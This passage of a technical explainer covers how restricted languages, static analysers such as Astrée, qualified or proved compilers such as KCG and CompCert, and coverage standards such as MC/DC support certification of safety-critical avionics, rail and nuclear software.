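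A proof may also hold for mathematical integers but fail for the machine integers a program uses. By default, Kind 2 treats `int` as unbounded, so it can prove that the counter `n = 0 -> pre n + 1` is never negative. In a program that uses 32-bit integers and ticks 50 times a second, the counter overflows after about 497 days and can become negative. Engineers can avoid this mistake by declaring machine integers, which Kind 2 has supported since 2022. Its developers planned to add floating-point numbers, but the current feature list does not mention them.

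SCADE's model checker, Design Verifier, approximates floating-point numbers by exact fractions, which Pouzet warns is unsafe. Thales found that adding 0.5 to a time does not always give a later time with floating-point numbers, although it always does with fractions. Pouzet lists these numerical limits among the main obstacles to wider use, along with the skill and patience that proofs require from engineers who had hoped for a push-button tool.

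When engineers cannot prove a property, they can use the same observers to test it. At each tick, a tool called Lurette picks a random input that satisfies the assumption, runs the system for one tick, and uses the property observer to check the result. It has to choose inputs one tick at a time because a realistic input often depends on what the controller has just done. For example, if the controller has been braking a train, the next speed reading should not show the train accelerating hard.

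## Limits on loops, memory and tasks

The synchronous model behind Lustre assumes that each tick's calculations finish before the next tick, and a Silver proof in SPARK assumes that the program never runs out of memory. To check these assumptions, engineers need to know how many times each loop can repeat, how deeply functions can call one another, and which tasks share the processor. Critical code in any language therefore tends to avoid recursion, put a fixed upper bound on every loop, run a fixed set of tasks, and take no memory from the heap after start-up. The heap is a pool from which a running program can request memory in any amount and return it in any order.

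Holzmann's *Power of Ten* (2006) states most of these restrictions compactly. Gerard Holzmann, who headed a software reliability laboratory at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), complained that most coding standards contain well over 100 rules, that tools can't check many of them, and that programmers largely ignore them. Holzmann proposed ten rules for C, few enough to remember and strict enough for a tool to check. Four of them bear directly on time and memory:

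| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| No recursion, `goto` or jumps from one function into another | Tools can bound the stack and the running time |
| A fixed upper bound on every loop, which a tool can easily prove | No loop can run away |
| No heap allocation after start-up | Allocators take unpredictable amounts of time, and programmers often misuse them |
| No function pointers, and at most one level of pointer dereferencing | Tools can tell which function each call reaches and where data goes |

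The other six cover the length of functions, assertions, the scope of variables, checks on parameters and results, C's preprocessor, and compiler warnings.

Code breaks the loop rule if a tool cannot prove a bound on the number of iterations, even if the loop always ends in practice. A loop that follows a linked list to its end has no obvious bound, because a faulty list might lead back to its own beginning. The programmer can add a counter and return an error if the count exceeds a limit such as 1,000. For a loop that should run as long as the machine is on, such as a scheduler's, Holzmann reverses the rule and asks for a proof that the loop never ends.

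Holzmann reported "encouraging results" from experimental use at JPL but gave no fault counts. The better argument for the rules is that engineers can calculate properties of code that follows them.

### Stack and heap

When a program calls a function, it sets aside a block of memory, called a frame, for the function's local variables and the address to return to. Frames pile up on the stack until the functions finish. The most stack that a call to function f can need is

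S(f) = frame(f) + max S(g), over every function g that f calls.

Suppose the blade guard's main routine has a 64-byte stack frame. It calls `read_cover`, which needs 48 bytes, and `log_height`, which needs 32. `log_height` then calls `format_entry`, which needs 200. The deepest chain of calls takes 64 + 32 + 200 = 296 bytes. If an interrupt handler uses the same stack and needs 80 bytes, the engineer has to reserve 376 bytes.

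If `format_entry` could call itself, its equation would be S = 200 + S, which has no finite solution. MISRA C bans recursion for this reason.

Without heap allocation, the stack is the only part of the program's memory that grows, so bounding the stack bounds the total. The ban also prevents several common mistakes, such as using memory after freeing it or forgetting to free it. However, developers must choose the size of every table in advance. If the blade guard's log has room for 50 readings, they must also decide whether the 51st replaces the oldest one or is lost.

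### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is the longest it can take on any input. On a simple processor, engineers can bound it from the program's structure. They add the times of consecutive statements, take the time of the slower branch of each `if`, and multiply the time of a loop's slowest pass by the maximum number of passes.

Suppose a routine searches the log for its highest reading. The loop runs at most 50 times, each pass takes at most 40 cycles, and the rest of the routine takes 300. The bound is

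50 × 40 + 300 = 2,300 cycles.

At 20 million cycles per second, this is 115 microseconds, which meets a deadline of 150. If someone enlarges the log to 100 readings, the bound rises to 4,300 cycles, or 215 microseconds, and the routine may miss its deadline. The engineer can work this out without running the program, but only because the loop has a bound.

Caches make the calculation harder. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, so the time a read takes depends on what the processor did earlier. Suppose each pass includes two reads, and the figure of 40 cycles allows 2 cycles for each, which is enough only if the data is in the cache. A read that misses the cache takes 50 cycles. If all 100 reads missed, the routine would need 2,300 + 100 × 48 = 7,100 cycles, or 355 microseconds, more than twice the deadline. This bound is safe but probably far too high, because neighbouring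 readings usually enter the cache together. If an analysis tool could show that at most 12 reads miss, the bound would fall to 2,876 cycles, or about 144 microseconds, and the routine would pass. But that result might no longer hold if another task could interrupt the routine and replace the contents of the cache.

Programs on different cores of a multicore processor may compete for a shared cache or for main memory. The worst-case running time of one program then depends on what the others are doing, even if they share no data with it. Bagnara and colleagues say that C programmers can still roughly predict running times on simple processors, but that they cannot predict the maximum on current multicore designs without tools.

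*Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications* (Kästner, 2025) describes commercial tools from AbsInt, a German company that Kästner co-founded. StackAnalyzer computes an upper bound on stack usage, and aiT computes one on execution time. TimeWeaver combines static analysis with timings recorded from the running program. These timings reflect the real hardware, but they may not include the worst interference that other cores could cause.

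### Tasks that share a processor

A bound on each task's own running time doesn't guarantee that the task meets its deadline, because other tasks may interrupt it. Developers traditionally avoided this problem with a cyclic executive, which runs a list of functions in a fixed order within preset time slots. But any change to the software may force them to rearrange the slots, which is a lot of work in a large system.

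The Ravenscar profile is a subset of Ada's tasking features that lets tasks interrupt one another but keeps their timing analysable. Real-time specialists defined it at a 1997 workshop in Ravenscar, England. Dobbing and Burns (2003), in *The Ravenscar Profile for Real-Time and High Integrity Systems*, explain its main restrictions. The program has a fixed set of tasks, each started by the clock or by an event. Tasks share data only through protected objects, which admit one task at a time. The scheduler always runs the ready task with the highest priority.

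With a fixed set of tasks, engineers can calculate the longest time that each one might take to respond. Let Cᵢ be the worst-case execution time of task i, Tᵢ the shortest time between its activations, and Bᵢ the longest that a lower-priority task can hold it up. The worst response time Rᵢ is the smallest solution of

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Bᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ, summed over every task j with a higher priority,

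where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The sum is the time lost to interruptions. If the program could create tasks while running, nobody would know in advance which terms to include.

For example, suppose a braking task takes 3 milliseconds and runs every 10, while a lower-priority logging task takes 9 and has to finish within 20. We start with R = 9 for the logging task. The braking task interrupts it at least once, which gives 9 + 3 = 12. But 12 milliseconds is long enough for the braking task to run twice, so R becomes 9 + 2 × 3 = 15. The braking task doesn't run a third time within 15 milliseconds, so R stays at 15 and the logging task meets its deadline.

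Bᵢ has a bound only because of how Ravenscar handles shared data. Suppose the logging task is using a sensor reading that the braking task needs. A display task of medium priority could interrupt the logging task and run for a long time, and the braking task would have to wait for both. Ravenscar prevents this by raising the logging task, while it uses the reading, to the priority of the most urgent task that uses it, so the display task can't interrupt. If the logging task uses the reading for at most 1 millisecond, the braking task responds within 3 + 1 = 4 milliseconds. The same policy prevents deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for something the other holds.

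Other tools can rely on these restrictions. A model checker can determine whether data from an interrupt is still recent enough when it affects an output. SPARK's developers extended its flow analysis to Ravenscar programs, so the tool can compare the intended flow of data between tasks with the actual flow. If a developer accidentally leaves a task out of the finished program, the tool reports the mismatch as an error.

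Dobbing and Burns write as insiders, since Dobbing helped define the profile and designed its first implementation, which was certified at Level A of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. They acknowledge that the timing analysis can show whether tasks meet their deadlines, but not whether the deadlines are right.

### Astrée and the Airbus programs

Restricted code is also easier to check for run-time errors. The best-known evidence comes from Astrée, a tool that a team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in November 2001. Astrée is designed to prove that a C program never divides by zero, reads outside an array or causes a similar error. Unlike SPARK, it does not need the programmer to supply loop invariants.

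Astrée uses a method called abstract interpretation. For each point in the program, it computes a set that includes every value the variables can have there. If the set for `x` runs from 0 to 10, Astrée raises an alarm at `y = 1 / x` because the set includes 0. A program that produces no alarms has no run-time errors. However, an alarm may be false, because the set may include values that never occur.

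This fragment, adapted from the project's website, shows how false alarms arise:

```c
is_zero = (x == 0);
/* other code */
if (!is_zero) { y = 1 / x; }
```

The division is safe, but a tool that stores a separate range for each variable records only that `x` may be 0 and that `is_zero` may be true or false, so it raises an alarm. Astrée avoids this false alarm by recording how the two variables are related.

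In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) tested Astrée on a control program of 132,000 lines with about 10,000 global and static variables. They refined the tool on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that its alarms were false. Their earlier analyser had raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program. The refined one raised 11, and only three on some versions of the program. People have to investigate every alarm, and the team estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would mean several person-years of work.

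In November 2003, Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors in the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The analysis of the 132,000-line program took 80 minutes. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, later reported no false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines. The largest took nearly 12 hours to analyze.

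### From 467 alarms to none

The Airbus engineers Jean Souyris and David Delmas tested whether people outside the research team could get similar results. In *Astrée*, they analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines, and the first run produced 467 alarms.

Some alarms came from the way Astrée handles loops. It analyzes a loop repeatedly until the ranges of the variables stop growing. To avoid doing this forever, it sometimes enlarges a range in one jump, which is called widening. In one frequently used routine, widening turned an input range of roughly −5,000 to 6,700 into an output range of about −1 million to 1.4 million. Where the program applied the routine again to the result, the range grew until Astrée reported a possible overflow. The Astrée team added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms.

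Many of the remaining alarms came from a routine that estimates values between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, which was always greater than 1 in the table the engineers examined. Astrée had combined all the possible positions in the table and so discarded the information about which entries were neighbours. The engineers inserted an instruction to analyse each position separately, and the number of alarms fell to 11.

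At least one of the 11 alarms was a real error. The program checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25, then read them again and divided by their sum. Because the registers can change between the two readings, the sum could be zero. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms, which was necessary because one alarm can hide another. After raising an alarm at `y = 1 / x`, Astrée assumes `x` is not 0 from then on, so it raises no alarm at a second division by `x`.

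A proof of this kind also depends on the information engineers give the tool about the outside world, such as the range of each sensor. The version of Astrée that Cousot and colleagues describe assumed that no floating-point input was "not a number", the value that received full marks from the arithmetic grader.

### How much depended on the restricted code

The Astrée team could not ask for changes to the flight-control code, so its success depended on restrictions the code already followed. The programs used no heap memory and used pointers only to pass arguments to functions. They also had no recursion, so Astrée could analyse each call as if it were replaced by the function's body. With unlimited recursion, this replacement would never end.

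The fixed schedule also helped. Airbus generated most of the code from block diagrams in SCADE or its own earlier notation, and settled the order of all the calculations at design time. The main loop runs until the computer is switched off, but flights are finite, so the engineers gave Astrée a limit of 3.6 million ticks, or ten hours at 10 milliseconds per tick.

Cousot and colleagues show why the limit matters with the example of a routine that smooths an input between −20 and 20. Rounding errors might enlarge the result by a factor of up to 1.00000012 at each tick. Without a time limit, Astrée could not rule out an eventual overflow. Over 3.6 million ticks, the result can grow by a factor of at most about 1.54, so it stays below 31.

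Generated code was harder to analyze in some ways. Blanchet and colleagues found that it often stored a test's result in a Boolean variable and used it much later, where a person would have written a single `if`. Tracking the relations between Booleans and numbers removed many false alarms, but groups of up to 36 Booleans made the analysis extremely slow. The team limited each group to three, which worked well for these programs.

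The analysis was less automatic for other kinds of code. Delmas and Souyris also tried Astrée on a program that converts data between formats, which uses many data structures and little floating-point arithmetic. The tool raised few false alarms, but the engineers could not remove one of them until Astrée's developers changed the tool. Delmas and Souyris warned that any change to a program might require the developers' help again.

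A much larger test involved 1.6 million lines of Airbus software whose tasks run under a real-time operating system, without the fixed order of the flight-control code. The researchers built AstréeA, a successor to Astrée, for such programs. After four years, the prototype could analyse the whole program but still raised many alarms, according to *INS*, a page from the French national research agency (ANR). Astrée had raised no false alarms on earlier programs. The less regular scheduling probably explains part of the difference, though this program was also several times larger.

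Airbus began using Astrée on the A380's flight-control software at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues later reported in *Formalise to automate* that Airbus was revising all its design and verification processes for avionics software to make the most of formal techniques. AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. Kästner lists it as a current product that also checks MISRA rules and detects deadlocks and data races, in which tasks access the same data without proper coordination.

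## Trusting the compiler and the code generator

Astrée analyses C and Kind 2 analyses Lustre, but an aircraft's computers run machine code. If a compiler changes a program's meaning during translation (miscompilation), a property that a tool has proved for the source may be false for the machine code.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give a small example:

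```c
int compare (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

A function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 should return 0, but one version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, translated it into code that returned 1. The compiler may have treated 255 as −1, because the same eight bits represent 255 in an unsigned variable and −1 in a signed one. Analyzing the source would not reveal the fault, because the source is correct.

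Developers often turn off a compiler's optimisations in the hope of avoiding such faults, but this makes programs slower. AbsInt's *User Story* describes a flight-control computer with about 125,000 lines of code, whose developers first used GCC without optimisation. As they added functions, they struggled to keep the program within its time limits. Turning off optimisation also doesn't remove every fault. Yang and colleagues found four bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM, another free compiler, that appeared with optimisation switched off.

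### Qualifying the tool

Tool qualification is evidence that a tool can be trusted enough for its users to check its output less, or not at all. In avionics the guidance is in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the harm an error in the tool could do and on the assurance level of the software:

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
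|---|---|---|---|---|
| It produces part of the software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and developers also rely on its results to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It checks the software and could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool needs no qualification if developers fully check its output by other means. Most avionics compilers need none because developers test the machine code against the requirements anyway. Qualification covers only a particular use of a tool, so developers may rely on its unchecked output only if it has been qualified for their project, as AdaCore explains.

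SCADE's code generator, KCG, translates SCADE models into C or Ada. Jean-Louis Colaço of ANSYS, the company that develops SCADE, reported in 2017 that KCG was qualified at TQL-1. To achieve this, according to Colaço and colleagues, the developers wrote formal specifications of the source language and of the intermediate languages used in translating a model to C. Inference rules define the checks on types, clocks, causality and initialisation, and rewrite rules define how constructs such as state machines become simpler equations. One team wrote the compiler from these documents, and an independent team tested it against them. For instance, programmers can implement the rule that `pre` needs a fully defined stream, and testers can use the same rule to identify models that KCG should reject.

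KCG has about 50,000 lines of code, and its unit tests have about 500,000. The rules for the checks fill about 100 pages, and the detailed design fills more than 1,000. The developers wrote KCG in OCaml, a functional language that was an unusual choice for a qualified tool in 2005. They persuaded assessors by arguing that OCaml code stays close to the formal rules it implements. They also had to simplify the support code that manages OCaml's memory and build a tool to measure how much of the OCaml code their tests covered.

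Outside aviation, TÜV SÜD (2016) certified version 6.6 of KCG for use up to SIL 3 under IEC 61508, SIL 4 in rail and ASIL D in cars. The certificate covered only that version and was valid for five years.

With a qualified KCG, users may skip verifying that the generated C matches the SCADE model. They still have to check the model against its requirements and need a C compiler to turn the generated code into machine code.

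### Why general compilers are harder to qualify

SCADE's designers could leave out features that would have been hard to specify, and KCG translates the remaining ones into a small core. A C compiler has to accept a language that others defined, including hundreds of cases where the C standard does not fully define the behaviour. A tester who gets a surprising result must first work out whether the program had a definite meaning. Nobody has written down precisely what many of a compiler's optimisations should preserve, so testers can only check them against examples.

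A language subset makes it easier to trust the compiler. MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, excludes unions, bit fields and enumerations from its safety software and minimizes type conversions. According to AbsInt's *User story*, the aim is to make the compiler's behaviour as explicit as possible.

Rust compilers have followed a similar route. AdaCore (2023) announced the first qualification of a Rust compiler in November 2023. The engineers chose a subset of Rust to support and wrote a rigorous specification of it. They matched the Rust project's existing tests to the specification, wrote new ones where needed, and then tested the compiler on the customer's platform with the customer's own settings. A project that used different settings could not assume that the same evidence applied. The libraries that a Rust program normally relies on need certification too.

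### Proving a C compiler correct

Testing can show that a compiler translated many programs correctly, but a proof can cover all of them. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved most of it correct with Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. A proof assistant helps people construct a proof and then checks every step. The CompCert manual gives the main theorem, which in slightly simplified form is:

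If CompCert compiles source program S to code C without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of C improves on one of the behaviours that S allows.

A program's observable behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and whether and how it ends. This excludes running time and memory use, so engineers still need to calculate worst-case time and stack size.

The words "one of the behaviours" are needed because the C language often allows a program several. The call `difference(next_reading(), next_reading())` could return 5 or −5, and CompCert may produce code for either. The words "improves on" cover undefined behaviour, such as S reading outside an array. The compiled code C may then do something more sensible than crash, but the theorem does not guarantee what. The theorem is therefore most useful for programs that another tool has shown to be free of such errors. If a sound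 tool such as Astrée proves a property of every behaviour of S, that property also holds for the compiled code.

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes through eight intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof. Many of these proofs use induction on the structure of the program. For example, a pass might translate `a + b` into code that computes `a` in one register, computes `b` in another, and adds them. The proof assumes that the translations of `a` and `b` are correct, so it only has to show that computing `b` does not overwrite the result for `a`, and that the processor's addition gives the sum C requires. Together, the 15 proofs imply the main theorem.

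CompCert has fewer optimisations than ordinary compilers because each new one needs a proof. Its code generally runs about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, and about 10% slower than GCC's at the first level of optimisation.

### What the proof leaves out

About 10% of CompCert's algorithms have no proof. The proved part starts after the compiler has read and simplified the source, and it ends with a description of assembly code, which separate programs turn into an executable. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything users have to trust besides the proof in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*.

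Some of the reported faults are mundane. CompCert's last step prints each instruction as text, and in one experimental version it printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. A more serious fault affected a built-in operation for copying blocks of memory. On four types of processor, an incorrect test of whether two registers were the same led CompCert to produce wrong code without warning. Neither fault invalidated the proofs, because the proofs did not cover the faulty code.

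The proof also relies on mathematical descriptions of C and of each processor's instructions. If a description is wrong, CompCert may preserve the wrong meaning. The theorem doesn't cover faults in the chip itself. The proof depends on Coq as well, and researchers have found about one critical bug in it per year. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that such a bug would let a faulty optimisation through by accident, since the CompCert developers would have to trigger it unknowingly and both review and testing would have to miss it.

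Certifiers require more evidence than a proof. The CompCert project announced in March 2026 that the compiler had been qualified for a new computer on two regional airliners, the ATR 42 and 72. This was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a particular compiler. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, carried out the qualification with guidance from Airbus, and the project called it "a huge effort".

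The credit can reduce testing. According to AbsInt's announcement, carried in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, formal verification of the source can now replace some of the tests used to show that the machine code meets the low-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs.

### Vélus: from Lustre to assembly code

KCG has a formal specification but no machine-checked proof. *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre* (Bourke, Brun and colleagues, 2017) presents Vélus, a research compiler that has such a proof. Vélus translates Lustre into one of CompCert's intermediate languages and CompCert compiles the result, so their proofs combine into one that runs from stream equations to assembly code.

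Let node *f* turn the input streams *xs* into the output streams *ys*. If Vélus compiles *f* successfully and the inputs have the right types, the theorem guarantees that the assembly code repeats this cycle forever:

load *xs*(0), store *ys*(0), load *xs*(1), store *ys*(1), load *xs*(2), store *ys*(2), …

The original theorem applied only if the equations had a solution, and some have none. Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet's *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler* gives the example of a node that divides 42 by a counter running down from 3. It outputs 14, 21 and 42, then divides by zero at the fourth tick. In the original semantics this node has no output streams, not even for the first three ticks, so the theorem does not apply to it.

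Their 2025 version of the theorem replaces this hidden condition with the explicit condition that the program has no run-time errors. They also proved that a program meets this condition if it passes a simple check of its text. The program must never convert a floating-point number to an integer, and it may divide integers only by constants other than 0 and −1 and shift values only by constants smaller than the word size. (Dividing the most negative integer by −1 gives a result too large to store.) If Vélus compiles a program that passes this check, the assembly code is correct for all inputs of the right types. The check rejects many harmless divisions, but some control software uses integer division only to search tables, where the divisor is a constant.

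Researchers extended Vélus to support resets in 2020 and state machines in 2023, though the 2025 theorem does not yet cover state machines. Colaço and colleagues named a computer-checked proof as the next step for KCG. Vélus still lacks the graphical tools that industrial users need.

### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues tested ordinary compilers and CompCert with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour and anything else that would give a program more than one valid result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two compilers agreed and a third differed, the third was probably wrong.

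"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports, including 79 for GCC and 202 for LLVM. Every compiler tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until the bug is fixed.

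CompCert had faults too, but in different places. It translated this function so that it always returned 0:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the correct result is always 1. CompCert had compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This fault and five similar ones were in the unproved code that prepares the source for translation. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to these conversions. Two other bugs produced instructions with numbers too large for the processor's format, because the description of the processor omitted the limit. The assembler rejected these instructions, so the bugs didn't produce a wrong program.

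After these repairs, Csmith found no more wrong code in CompCert in about six years of processor time. It found no bugs in CompCert's optimising passes, where all the other compilers had them. This is strong evidence that the proofs work, but Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so it could not have found faults in how CompCert handles them. The numbers for GCC and LLVM are from 2011 and do not measure the current versions.

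### Checking each translation

Developers can check what a compiler did to their own program instead of establishing that it is always right. DO-178C requires a form of this at Level A, where developers must separately verify any machine code the compiler adds that cannot be traced to a line of source, such as an array bounds check. They often do this by compiling a sample of each construct they use and comparing the result with the source by hand, so a language subset with fewer constructs requires fewer samples.

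Translation validation automates the comparison. A separate program examines the input and output of a translation and tries to show that they have the same meaning. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how the nuclear company Framatome uses it for reactor-protection software. Engineers draw a diagram from more than 100 types of predefined block, and a generator turns it into C that consists mostly of calls to those blocks. A verifier then reads the diagram and the C code, and checks that:

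- both contain the same blocks, with the same settings;
- both contain the same connections between blocks;
- for every connection, the program calls the block that sends a signal before the block that receives it.

Suppose an adder and a comparator both feed a multiplier. The program can call the adder and the comparator in either order, but it must call both before the multiplier. Otherwise the multiplier would use a value left over from the previous cycle. The verifier treats delay blocks separately because they are meant to use the previous value, like `pre` in Lustre.

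The verifier checks the generated C code and shares no source code with the generator, so a single fault cannot both cause an error and hide it. CompCert compiles the C code only after this check succeeds. The check is simple because the generated code runs straight from top to bottom. The check covers only how the blocks are connected, and Framatome qualifies the code inside each block separately.

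Validation can also be attractive for ordinary C. Gernot Heiser leads the design of seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Monniaux and Boulmé report that Heiser prefers validating GCC's output to using CompCert, because CompCert's description of C might differ from the one in seL4's proofs. If it did, an error could go undetected even if both proofs were correct.

### Cost and reach

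| Approach | What the evidence covers | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification by process and tests | The tool in its qualified version and use | Specifications, reviews and tests | A fault that no test or review exposed |
| Proof of the compiler | Every program that meets the theorem's conditions | Proofs for every pass and every new optimisation | A fault in an unproved part or in the description of a language |
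| Validation of each output | One translation of one program | A checker, which must run again after every change | A fault in the checker, or a correct translation that it cannot confirm |

For a single project with an ordinary compiler, validation may be the cheapest option if a suitable checker exists. The cost of qualifying a compiler or proving it correct is easier to justify when many projects use the same tool, as about a hundred Level A systems have done with SCADE.

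Developers can also combine proof and validation inside one compiler. Berard and Kreckel found that CompCert handled Framatome's generated code inefficiently because it copied each signal separately. In an experimental version, an unproved routine finds neighbouring copies to merge, and a proved checker accepts the change only if it preserves the program's meaning. On 82 processors in a realistic reactor system, the routines that bring in input signals ran 1.9 times as fast on average, partly because the generator also put the signals in a better order. The new version also proves most of the translation of memory copies, where the older CompCert had silently produced wrong code. Framatome still has practical and administrative work to do before it can use the new version in its product.

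Berard and Kreckel see the main benefit of a trustworthy translation when engineers alter one part of a diagram years after the original tests, because it is then easier to argue that nothing else in the program has changed. They do not expect any of this to replace tests of the complete reactor system.

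## What the standards credit and what fault counts show

Developers restrict a language partly to satisfy a certifier, and the credit they get for doing so differs between industries. Avionics developers get very little credit for the restriction itself, but a restricted language can make much of the other certification evidence easier to produce.

### Where the restriction enters the file

According to Mobility Engineering, DO-178C requires a coding standard, a language with unambiguous syntax, naming conventions and limits on complexity. Developers choose the coding standard themselves, and DO-178C does not require MISRA C, SPARK or any other subset. Most choose MISRA C or its C++ counterpart. The F-35 fighter's programmers used a different set of C++ rules, JSF++ AV.

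The developers define their coding standard during planning and must later show that the source code conforms to it. AdaCore's *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives* lists these as separate objectives, two of the 71 that apply at Level A. A checking tool's report can serve as evidence of conformance if the developers have qualified the tool to TQL-5, the least strict tool qualification level.

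The larger benefit comes from the objectives that source code be verifiable, accurate and consistent. AdaCore illustrates the work involved with a single line:

```ada
Arr (Index) := (X * Y) / Z;
```

A reviewer must confirm that all four variables have values, that `Index` is within the array's bounds, that the product does not overflow, that `Z` is not zero, and that the result fits the array's element type. SPARK's proof tool checks all of this automatically, and AdaCore says that such checks almost entirely replace manual review of the source.

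### Standards that name subsets

The automotive, rail and general industrial standards recommend language subsets by name, in tables that rate each technique by assurance level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains the automotive notation: two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to justify what they did instead.

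| Standard | Language subset | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Not named, but Levels A to C require a coding standard | Optional, and proof may replace some tests |
| ISO 26262 Part 6 | Highly recommended at every ASIL | Formal verification recommended at ASIL C and D |
| EN 50128 | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 |
| IEC 61508 Part 3 (2010) | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 |

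The rail ratings come from EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716.

ISO 26262 also permits C, despite its loose definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) sets out the standard's criteria for choosing a language, which include an unambiguous definition and support for handling run-time errors. C meets neither of these, but the standard allows coding guidelines or the development environment to compensate for a language's shortcomings, so a carmaker can use C together with MISRA C.

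Formal methods have had a more contested history. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes their recommendation in the rail standard EN 50128 to earlier successful rail projects that used the B-method, in which engineers refine a mathematical specification step by step into code. One signalling system developed this way runs on more than 100 metro lines. The paper also cites a European analysis that forecast, but did not measure, benefits of about five times the cost.

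*The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) describes a draft Ministry of Defence standard that required formal specification and verification of all safety-critical software. Several defence companies tried to get it withdrawn, but the ministry issued it in 1991 and imposed it on the SHOLIS helicopter project. A later version of the standard recommended civil standards such as DO-178 instead. Major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory at SIL 4 in IEC 61508.

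### MC/DC

Avionics developers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* how the testing requirements increase with the level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

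Suppose the blade guard applies its brake according to this rule:

```
brake = (cover_open and blade_turning) or stop_pressed
```

Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | `cover_open` | `blade_turning` | `stop_pressed` | `brake` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

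Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the cover, and the outcome changes, so the cover independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the blade, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the stop button. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. Code that left out the stop button would pass both of those tests.

Testing all combinations of n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, whereas MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1. The difference is small for the three conditions here, eight tests against four, but real avionics code contains much longer decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that of about 20,000 logical expressions in five Level A systems, roughly four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years.

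MC/DC can still miss simple mistakes. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place:

```
brake = cover_open and (blade_turning or stop_pressed)
```

This version passes all four tests, which also achieve full MC/DC on it. But the stop button now does nothing while the cover is closed. A tester working from the requirement "pressing stop always applies the brake" would probably try the button with the cover closed and find the fault. For this reason, Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage should be used to measure tests, not to write them. Tests written from the code tend to repeat its mistakes, and they cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer never implemented.

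Carmakers use the same measure, though ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC only at ASIL D. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) describes tools that generate test inputs for code that existing tests have missed, because closing such gaps by hand is expensive.

### Which tests proof may replace

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers prove some properties that they would otherwise have to test. The analysis must be sound, meaning it must never report that a property holds when it does not. A bug finder that does not report uncertain cases fails this condition.

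Proof mainly replaces tests that check low-level requirements with normal and abnormal inputs. For the blade guard, one such requirement was that a component compare the sensor count with 410. Developers would normally test it with counts such as 409, 410 and 411. If they write the requirement as a contract and prove it, the proof covers every count and they can drop those tests. They must still run the complete machine to check that the blade stops within one second, because that depends on the processor, the motor and the brake.

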